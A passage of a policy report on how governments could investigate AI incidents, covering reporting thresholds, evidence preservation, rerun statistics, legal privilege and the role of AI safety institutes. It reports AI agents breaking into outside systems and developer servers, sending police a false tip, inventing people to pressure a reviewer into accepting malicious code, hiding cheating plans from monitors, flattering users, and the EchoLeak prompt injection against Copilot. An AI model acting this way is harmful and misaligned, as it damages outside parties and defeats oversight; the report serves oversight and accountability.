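6. try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly
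7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

The public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and the developers themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Kara concludes from this that those laws have important gaps.

Requiring companies to report near misses would help because a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt. Hoefer adds that near misses can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident reveals what failed on one occasion. A rival proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require companies to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while reporting of near misses would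 stay voluntary. This would reduce companies' paperwork, but it would leave the decision to report near misses to the people with the most to lose, such as the OpenAI staff who dismissed the alarm in June.

Arnold and Llerena make the fuller case for investigating events before release. Developers usually have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell, and they may run them with fewer safeguards. They are also likely to be the first and most expert users of their own models. If a law covers models only after public release, the government will not learn of incidents during the period when it knows least about a model.

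Kara argues that investigations should be compulsory because the voluntary ones produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to settle important questions. The EU heard about the breach, but its rules don't require an outsider to investigate it or OpenAI to share what it learned with other developers.

The third recommendation would limit investigations to "sufficiently serious" cases. A developer could report dozens of near misses a year in a paragraph each, and the investigator would take up only the few that might have ended very badly. In a newspaper article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena similarly call for a federal investigator that would open cases "only upon clear triggers" and keep to the incident, so that one breach would not allow it to search the whole company.

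### Three events

The table applies the thresholds to the Hugging Face breach, the intrusion into the Medicare portal and the death of a chatbot user. The last is based on the case of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide; OpenAI denies responsibility. He died before SB 53 took effect, so the table assumes a similar death now.

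| Rule or proposal | What it would start | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal | User's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Report to the state | No, according to state officials | No; no injury and no known deception | Probably not; a single death counts only after loss of control or tampering with weights |
| EU AI Act and code | Report to the AI Office | Probably; OpenAI notified the EU | Doubtful; little known harm, and none of it in the EU | Yes, if the chatbot contributed to the death |
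| AI Kill Switch Act | Report and possible shutdown order | Perhaps not; it happened in a test | Depends on whether the agent's work was a structured test | Unclear |
| Federal guidance of October 2026 | Voluntary report | Yes | Probably | Probably not; talking to the user was the chatbot's task |
| GovAI's brief | Report, plus an investigation if serious enough | Both | Report; an investigation is less certain | Depends on the types of harm in the law |
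| Markey's bill | Investigation | Yes | Probably | Probably not; its remit centres on attacks |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | Investigation | If a majority votes for it | If a majority votes for it | Doubtful, even with a vote |
| NTSB's railway rule, applied to AI | Compulsory investigation | Only if the damage was substantial | No | Yes |

Rules based on harm tend to cover the death but not the Medicare intrusion, while rules based on control tend to cover only the intrusion. Most of SB 53's categories require both, and the law probably covers none of the three events. An investigator would need one trigger for serious harm from any AI system and a separate one for agents that break out of their limits, whether or not they do any damage.

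### Finding out

In aviation, the NTSB writes the rules on who must notify it of an accident, and the loss of an airliner is easy to notice. The victim of an AI agent may not know that anything has happened, or may find an intruder without knowing who sent it. For several days, Hugging Face did not know who had sent its intruder. If agents carried a reliable mark of origin, as GovAI recommends, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day, although an agent trying to hide might remove the mark.

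An investigator would depend heavily on developers, who are often slow to notice incidents. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic took 72 days to discover this, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and told the police in early October. California's 15-day limit would not have shortened most of that delay, because it starts when the company discovers the incident. A deadline would have helped more in the Medicare case. OpenAI had noted the intrusion by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have brought its email to Canberra forward by two weeks.

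To shorten the time before incidents are discovered, a law would have to make developers search their records regularly. The developers that did so after the Hugging Face breach found earlier incidents that nobody had noticed. Members of the public and journalists can also reveal some incidents. SB 53 lets any member of the public report an incident, though the state has to review only the reports that come from developers. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

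In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents to the government immediately, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. An investigator could receive copies of those disclosures, but it should also have its own channel for reports. Otherwise, the government could decide which incidents the investigator learned about.

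### Ten cases a year

Suppose an investigative body employs fifty people who can read training records and server logs, and they work in teams of five on one case at a time. It would close ten cases a year if each case took a year, or five if each took two years, the upper end of the NTSB's target.

A staff of fifty investigators is a generous assumption. The UK's AI Security Institute, the best-funded body of its kind, has just over 100 technical staff and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. At the same rate per head, fifty investigators would cost around £33 million a year, which is more than the $10 million the institute's American counterpart gets.

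OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, by TechRadar's count. The article's author, who co-founded a security company, puts the true number at over 80. About half of the incidents affected an outside party. At the disclosed rate, there would be about 90 cases a year, some 45 of them affecting outsiders. Investigating all 90 would take 450 people, and investigating only those that affected outsiders would take 225.

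The rate could easily be wrong. Some of the incidents happened before July and came out only because companies searched old records, which inflates the rate. But the count covers only what four companies' agents did in training and testing. It leaves out the hundreds of thousands of agent tools that, according to Matias and Zhang, people had downloaded or put to use by early 2026.

Some cases would need less than a year. METR and Redwood's three investigators answered a good part of their questions after six days at OpenAI, with a lot of help from AI. If six teams took year-long cases and the other four spent three months on each of theirs, the same fifty people would close 22 cases a year. They could also combine cases with a common cause. Anthropic's models broke into several companies because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left machines connected to the internet while the models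 were told they were offline. One investigation could cover all the victims. US law already lets the NTSB decide how detailed each inquiry should be and ask the Department of Transportation to gather the facts in some cases.

An investigator with capacity for ten to twenty cases a year could be required to investigate every case in which an agent seriously damages an outside organisation or takes over a developer's own servers, as long as such events stay rare. It would have to be selective about deaths linked to chatbots, as the NTSB is about road crashes, because nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year and a growing share of them will have talked to a chatbot beforehand. It could select a few deaths in which the conversations survive and the same model keeps appearing.

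## Powers to obtain and protect evidence

An investigator who opens a case three months after an incident may find the evidence gone. In the hospital case, the broker deletes its agent's transcript after thirty days. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had begun rebuilding its servers before Wijk and colleagues arrived, and they saw only what the company agreed to show them.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote in The Guardian on 8 September 2026 that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the breach. In the passages that Common Dreams quotes, they call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, employ people able to examine the systems, and bring in outside experts such as METR. Developers would get protections in return. The body would open a case only after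 a clear trigger and investigate only that incident, the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that a company did not face several investigations of the same event. Two weeks earlier, at an event described by LawAI (2026), Arnold had said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient".

It would be hard to guarantee an AI incident investigator priority over other authorities. Under the US Code, an NTSB investigation has priority over those of other federal agencies, but not over those of the states. If Congress copied that clause for AI, the FTC would have to wait, but California and the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August could proceed. Congress could also give the investigator priority over the states, but then a slow investigation would delay their cases too.

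### Keeping the records

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents, but *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep or what investigation follows. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, but this does not cover routine monthly deletion of server logs.

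After an air accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage and records until the NTSB takes custody of them. An AI developer could likewise be required to suspend automatic deletion as soon as it suspected an incident. This would help only if the developer suspected the incident before the relevant records were deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for thirty days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies normally did not store this data.

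Keeping records for only thirty days would often be too short. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover its agent's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Developers may keep records of their own agents' runs for longer, but a customer's agent could do the same damage. Automated monitoring will not reliably shorten the delay. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

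Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They recommend a longer initial period for agents that, for example, help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. GovAI recommends that policymakers specify what developers must preserve. If they do, a ninety-day minimum would cover cases like the Medicare and Philadelphia ones.

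Longer storage puts privacy at risk. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in passwords, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even after a company has replaced names with codes. A law could reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep long-term records of what agents do on other people's computers, but to keep ordinary conversations for a shorter period.

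A company also can't preserve what it never recorded. The NTSB ran into this problem investigating two fatal crashes in 2024 that involved Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. No federal rule requires such systems to record data in a crash, according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. Sidhu and colleagues doubt that AI agents' existing memory systems keep enough information to trace an incident, especially when several agents work together. The law would therefore have to specify what companies must record as well as how long they must keep it.

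Criminal law offers a useful precedent for protecting records held abroad. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, one country can ask another to quickly preserve computer data for at least sixty days while it prepares a formal request to see the data. State C could use this procedure to stop the broker in B from deleting the transcript, but only if both countries were parties to the treaty and C was investigating a crime, so the procedure would not be available to a safety investigator who suspected no crime. States could agree to preserve data for the same period in safety investigations without yet agreeing on who may read it.

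### What each record can establish

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out a choice. "Cognitive" here refers to observable behaviour and does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does. Few records are relevant to all three groups, so an investigator needs several kinds.

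| Evidence | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs with timestamps | The order of events and which component acted | An agent with enough access may alter them |
| Prompts from the developer and the user | What each told the agent to do or avoid | They do not show how the model interpreted them |
| Tool calls and the replies to them | Which systems the agent entered, with whose credentials, and what it received | They may omit permissions granted in an earlier session |
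| Reasoning records | What the agent wrote before it acted, such as a remark that a password was not its own | The written reasoning may differ from what produced the action |
| Model version and change log | Whether a recent update introduced the behaviour, and who else uses that version | Several small changes may have caused it together |
| Weights | How the same model behaves under controlled conditions | They are highly sensitive, and nobody can yet read a reliable explanation out of them |
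| Test settings | Which safeguards were off and what the agent could reach | Written settings may differ from the actual ones |
| Staff messages, alarms and approvals | Who knew what, when they knew it, and who let the run continue | People also make decisions in conversation |

Of these, reasoning records are the easiest to rely on too much, because they are in plain language. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, an agent's written reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But the same research found that strong training against such reasoning can teach a model to continue the misconduct while hiding its plan. An investigator therefore has to find out whether the developer rewarded or penalized the model's written reasoning during training. If so, a transcript with no sign of bad intent is weak evidence that there was none.

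Test settings matter because the same action can have different causes under different settings. Someone who had the transcripts of the attack on Hugging Face but not the settings might conclude that the agents had defeated a safeguard when OpenAI had switched it off.

Staff messages are the only item in the table that could explain why OpenAI's on-call team let the June run continue. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve records of who approved a change, what risks the company had accepted and how staff were supposed to pass on an alarm. These are ordinary office documents that an investigator could read without any knowledge of machine learning.

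### Why the output is rarely enough

A security flaw called EchoLeak shows how little a visible result can reveal about its cause. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to the user's inbox. Copilot would then disclose confidential data without the user clicking on anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it.

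The public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from them why Copilot followed the attacker's commands. It might have failed to distinguish them from the user's, or it might have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The leaked data would look the same in both cases, but the repairs would differ. Clearer labelling of emails, for example, might solve the first problem without helping with the second. To determine which occurred, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair.

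Even a developer with all of its own records can struggle to explain an incident. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem. Nobody could have identified this possible cause from the model's responses alone.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion earlier about robots. It describes a hypothetical case in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor at home. Her care robot, which should have called for help, is wandering about the room. It may have knocked her over, or she may have fallen by herself without the robot detecting it. A broken sensor, a lost network connection or a bad decision could explain why it didn't call. Winfield and colleagues want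 robots to carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would store what the sensors detected and how the robot responded. They would still want investigators to interview the witnesses and the people who designed and maintained the robot.

### Demanding the evidence

Most proposals, including Markey's bill, rely on subpoenas. A subpoena can be slow because the recipient may object, and the investigator must then ask a court to enforce it. It also works best for documents the investigator already knows about. OpenAI's keyword searches at first missed most of the transcripts the METR team needed, and a subpoena for "all relevant transcripts" could have produced the same incomplete set. A right to search the company's log systems directly would serve the investigator better.

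After showing credentials and a written notice of their authority, staff of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) may enter the property where an accident happened and inspect related records, processes and facilities. For an AI incident, the equivalent places would be the developer's offices and the systems that hold its training and test records, even if those systems were in a rented data centre in another state.

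Companies sometimes hire security experts through their lawyers, as OpenAI did with CrowdStrike, which can make the experts' work confidential. American courts do not always accept this claim to confidentiality. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach because it found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Legal privilege protects communications but not the facts in them, so an investigator who could not read a consultant's report could still examine the same servers.

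### Ortega's regime and binding repairs

Recommendations from Arnold and Llerena's investigator would presumably not be binding, like those of the NTSB, their model. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposes a government agency with more power in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). It would investigate the most dangerous incidents and could then order developers to change their safety and security procedures.

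Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in this argument, even if nobody comes to harm. The developer must report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Once the danger has passed, the agency may look for the root cause, using the developer's documents, extensive access to the model through its ordinary interface and some access to its internals.

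Ortega illustrates this with an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to the staff of an electricity grid. The developer had claimed that nobody could get around the model's safeguards. The agency obtains every request the attacker sent, along with the model's reasoning and tool use, and finds a new trick that got past the filter. Its staff vary the attacker's inputs and watch how the model's probabilities shift to establish which parts of the text made the trick succeed. The agency then turns the trick into a test and requires developers to run it before releasing their models. Other developers that had overlooked the same threat must amend their security cases.

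Speed is the best argument for giving the investigator this power. Ortega mentions the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, after which the FAA took more than four years to raise the minimum experience for airline co-pilots to 1,500 flight hours. AI developers release several models a year. The United States also has no equivalent of the FAA for AI, so an investigator that could only make recommendations would often have no regulator to send them to.

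An agency that both regulates and investigates would sometimes have to investigate tests it had itself required, and Congress separated the NTSB from the regulators to avoid this kind of conflict. A developer would also have reason to withhold information during the first investigation if the investigators could impose expensive changes on it the following month. Ortega's model is closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which both investigates and regulates American nuclear power plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant.

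Ortega's regime covers only models that a developer has released to the public, which would leave out most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It also gives developers an incentive to claim less, because only a broken claim counts as an incident they must report. Ortega acknowledges this incentive and suggests that the agency could review each security case before release to make sure it contains broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

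### Rerunning the failure

Investigators with access to the model can try to reproduce the failure. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent given the same task twice may do different things, and a rare failure can take a very long time to reappear.

Suppose that an agent fails with probability p on each run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is:

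1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance, the number of runs must be at least:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, p is 0.001 and n is 2,994.2, so the investigator needs 2,995 runs. With 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing the failure would be 63 percent. If each run took ten hours, all 2,995 would take nearly 30,000 hours of computing, or about twelve days with a hundred runs at a time.

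All this work would probably produce about three failures, too few to find a cause by comparison. To show that removing one instruction from the prompt halves the failure rate, an investigator would need about 47,000 runs with the instruction and 47,000 without it, under the usual statistical standards of a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

A preserved log makes a rare failure much easier to reproduce. Suppose the log shows that the hospital agent worked normally for 211 steps and came across the password at step 212. The investigator can restore everything the agent had seen up to that point and rerun only what follows. If the agent then uses the password one time in five, 14 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing it do so at least once. She can change one sentence of the instructions and try again the same afternoon. The failure was rare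 because the agent seldom came across a password, which she could not have known without the log.

The formula also assumes that each run is independent, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another through a message board. An investigator could rerun one of them alone 3,000 times and never see the attack, because no other agents would be sending it messages. A rerun may also differ from the incident because websites change and victims fix the security flaws that let an agent in. Ezell and colleagues therefore propose that developers keep the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, the surrounding software and the replies from each tool. Even then, a rerun that ends in the same failure shows that a particular cause is possible, while the log is the only record of whether that cause was present in the original incident.

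Reruns are more useful for testing a repair, but the same arithmetic limits them. If a repaired agent completes 2,995 runs without failing, the investigator can be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. An agent that does a million tasks a day could meet that standard and still fail hundreds of times daily.

### Interviews and self-incrimination

Investigators need to interview people as well as collect records. Records may show that an engineer closed an alarm at 2 a.m. but not that she had already closed forty false ones that night. The NTSB lets anyone it interviews bring a representative, who may be a lawyer, a union official or a friend. This matters for company employees, who may not want to be accompanied only by their employer's lawyer.

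The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows an employee to refuse to answer an investigator's question if the answer could incriminate her. Companies have no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him personally. An investigator could therefore get logs and staff messages from a developer even if all its employees declined to talk.

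Some federal agencies, including the NTSB, can order a witness to give essential testimony if the Attorney General approves. Prosecutors may not use that testimony, or anything they learn from it, against the witness. Such orders can ruin a later trial. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress in 1987 under this kind of protection, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial. An AI investigator would be wise to get what it can from the records and consult prosecutors before compelling anyone to testify.

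### Trade secrets, weights and classified systems

Developers will object that an investigator would learn how they train their models. The concern is reasonable, since the cause of an incident may lie in those details. Aviation investigators handle similar material from competing engine makers. The US Code allows the NTSB to publish a trade secret only to protect health and safety, and normally only after the company has had a chance to comment. The NTSB makes the final decision about what to publish, whereas OpenAI could remove almost anything from the METR team's report.

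The weights need stricter treatment because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards, and an agency of fifty people would probably be easier to steal from than a large developer. But investigators rarely need a copy. Ezell and colleagues suggest that they work on the developer's premises or through a special interface that exposes more of the model's internals than customers see. Ortega notes that no tool can yet reliably explain a model's output from its internals, so this access mainly helps by speeding up experiments with different inputs.

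The developer could meanwhile give the investigators a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. The investigators could then check months later that the model in the laboratory was the one from the incident. The developer should not be able to read the investigators' queries, because these would reveal whom and what they suspected. If agents had taken control of the company's servers, as they did at OpenAI, the investigators would also need a machine the agents had not compromised.

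Classified material is harder to handle. An AI system might fail while an intelligence agency is using it, or a developer might have found the same fault earlier in a secret military project. Investigators with security clearances could read the classified records and put sensitive findings in a classified annex. Officials might also classify findings that merely embarrassed them. Congress could require the public report to state that an annex exists and how many recommendations it contains, and let the relevant committees read the annex.

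### Publication

Removing sensitive material before publication has become more difficult, as the NTSB learned in May 2026. The law forbids the board to release cockpit voice recordings. While investigating the crash of UPS Flight 2976 in Louisville, Kentucky, its staff published spectrograms, which are images of the frequencies in a sound, because they were trying to identify a high-pitched ringing. Members of the public used AI tools to turn the images back into approximate audio. One of them, who said he knew nothing about audio, did it in about ten minutes, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). The board took down the public files of all its investigations to check them. When it had restored most of the rest, 41 were still under review.

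An AI investigator would face this risk with nearly every transcript. A reader might identify a user from the details of a conversation after an editor had removed the name, or reconstruct a working attack from the steps around a deleted password. Publishing nothing would be worse. Ezell and colleagues point out that if only a few officials see the evidence, the public needs another way to hold them to account, such as partial release or regular reports on trends. The investigator could promptly publish its findings and a list of the supporting evidence, and withhold the details of an attack until the affected companies had fixed the flaw.

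### Use in court

A report that faults a developer's safeguards would be very useful to anyone suing the developer. Monroy writes in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence of inadequate safeguards. Fear of lawsuits can also weaken the evidence before an incident happens. Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents and sharing what they know, which is another reason to make record-keeping compulsory.

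American aviation law deals with part of this problem. Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 of the US Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages over a matter that the report mentions. A widow suing an airline cannot read the board's "probable cause" to the jury, but she can still use the maintenance records and call her own experts. The NTSB's rules treat its investigators' factual reports separately from the board's conclusions, so a court may admit the investigators' measurements but not the board's opinions.

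The same protection for AI reports would not and should not shield developers from lawsuits. If a company could withhold a staff message from everyone else by giving it to the investigator, it would hand over everything. The law would have to state that giving records to the investigator does not remove anyone's existing right to demand them.

Congress would also need to reconsider the word "damages" in any clause copied from aviation law. California's suit against OpenAI seeks civil penalties and a court order, so the clause might not keep an investigator's conclusions out of a case like that. OpenAI's engineers would then have reason to think the investigator was working for the attorney general. Extending the protection to penalty cases would deprive a state of what might be the best available account of the incident, but it is probably the better choice, with California left free to subpoena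 the logs and reach its own conclusions.

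## The role of AI safety institutes

Many of the people who could interpret training records for an investigator already work for governments, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the European Commission's AI Office. A government short of money might have one of these bodies investigate incidents. But an institute may have tested the model before it failed, so it could have to review its own work. In July 2026, an incident happened during AISI's tests.

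### Powers after an incident

The UK's AISI has no statutory powers and sees new models early only under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, which few outsiders can do. If an AI agent broke into a British hospital's computer systems, AISI could rerun the agent's model with those filters off and publish the results. It could also ask the developer for the logs, but the developer could refuse, and AISI could not fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model.

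CAISI also lacks legal powers and has less freedom to publish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally obliged to listen to its staff. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told it to stop publishing its model assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By November it had no permanent director, and the White House had asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to two former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some people expect this to bring the centre more attention and money, but it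 would also make it harder for the centre to publish a finding that embarrassed the president.

CAISI's parent, the Department of Commerce, does have legal powers, and earlier in 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

Voluntary federal guidance issued in October 2026 advises developers to preserve the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The guidance also asks developers to send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISI and the National Security Agency. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has called reporting a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies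 to report incidents* mentions no penalty or means of checking compliance. The force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

The AI Office has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for refusing access to its model.

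Whistleblowers, the Act's scientific panel and businesses that build on a model can all alert the AI Office to a problem. But the Office depends on national authorities for physical force, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, so its own officials could not force their way into a building.

However, the Commission has these powers to enforce the Act, and a model can cause an incident without any breach of it. After a serious incident with one of the most capable models, the developer investigates itself and proposes what the regulator should do. The Commission may then do nothing, and it has no duty to publish an account of the causes.

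The AI Office may also lack the staff it needs. In late 2025 it had about 125 staff in six units, some of which promote AI. Gardhouse and colleagues report that its base pay for senior technical jobs is $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. They also found no clear plan for how it would get computing power. An investigator who had to rerun a rare failure 3,000 times would need a lot of it. AISI, by contrast, has priority access to Britain's national supercomputers.

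| After an incident | AISI | CAISI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compel records | No | No | Yes, with fines for refusal |
| Test the model | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Can require access |
| Publish findings | Yes | Told in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments | Within confidentiality rules; no duty to explain causes |
| Impose sanctions | No | No | Fines, restrictions and withdrawal from the market |

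### The incident at AISI

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. It ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and the developers' filters were off.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

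Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five, compared with one of the 35 with Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These rates may exaggerate the difference between the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

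AISI handled the aftermath well. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It then reviewed every run, warned the people affected and published an account that includes its own mistakes. But its monitoring was not designed to watch the tests as they ran, and the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

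These were the institute's decisions, and an investigator would have to weigh them against the behaviour of the models. AISI argues that the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. This may well be right, but AISI has an interest in that conclusion, because the episode counts as more of a discovery if the models were more to blame. AISI presents it as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

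AISI's agents began acting against outsiders four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, which had also started in a hacking test. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. An outside investigator would also ask who at the institute had read OpenAI's announcement that week and whether anyone had suggested a pause.

No British body was responsible for investigating. AISI said it planned to have METR conduct an independent review, and that they were still working out its scope. METR had apparently not published a review by early December. METR is probably the best-qualified outside reviewer, but it already works with AISI. AISI would also have to agree to the terms of the review, as OpenAI did for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

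### Investigate, lend staff or stand aside

Speed is the best argument for letting an institute investigate. AISI's staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, whereas a new agency might take years to hire people who could do the same. An institute also has secure computers, contacts at the developers and records of how earlier versions of a model behaved.

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill to test their models would have to consider how each critical report might affect its next test. A developer that disliked a report could delay access to its next model and blame a busy release schedule. Parliament or Congress could remove this pressure by giving the institute a legal right of access to models and records. But the developers' engineers might then become more guarded during ordinary tests, since anything they said could appear in a later investigation.

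AI safety institutes have influential supporters, but few have called for the institutes to investigate incidents. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. AISI mostly tests models, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what AISI does.

If safety institutes lent staff to an investigation, they would supply technical skills while an independent investigator made the decisions. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the investigator could have demanded OpenAI's staff messages while engineers on loan from AISI or CAISI reran GPT-5.6 Sol. The engineers would answer to the investigator-in-charge and have no vote on the finding of cause. They would also have to withhold the evidence from their own institute until publication, or the developer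 would suspect the institute of using it to prepare its next test.

The federal investigator that Arnold and Llerena propose would come close to this, although the outside experts they name are from METR, not CAISI. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants them to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. Institute staff could do that work if the investigator gave them the authority.

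The institutes would have less capacity for their own work. Two teams of five working on year-long cases would occupy nearly a tenth of AISI's technical staff. CAISI has less than a third of AISI's total staff and could hardly spare one team.

Even an engineer on loan from a safety institute can have a conflict of interest. If she tested the model in March and missed the fault that caused an accident in June, she would be investigating her own work. An institute that advised the developer on its safeguards would have the same conflict. It would then make sense for the institute to leave the investigation to others and serve as a witness, handing over its test records and answering questions, much as the FAA does when an air crash raises doubts about its rules. AISI accepted part of this argument when it sought an outside review of its July tests.

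However, a strict rule would exclude AISI from most of the important cases. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release and found vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable that the developers list in their documentation. It would still be free to investigate Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not let it test before release.

Lending staff therefore looks like the best default, as long as nobody who tested a model joins an investigation of it. The whole institute should stand aside when the incident happened in its own tests or when its advice may have contributed. For the July incident, an investigator could have looked for engineers in universities or abroad. Australia's AI Safety Institute would be an obvious place to ask, but it signed an agreement in May 2026 to work with AISI on testing methods and share research, so an investigator would have to decide whether it was independent enough.

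### When another government controls access

An investigator in London would also need access to the models, and most of the important ones belong to American companies. AISI's access to these models quickly became uncertain in September 2026.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* recounts a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Cairncross, who led the office, had helped to stop CAISI's publications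 in June.

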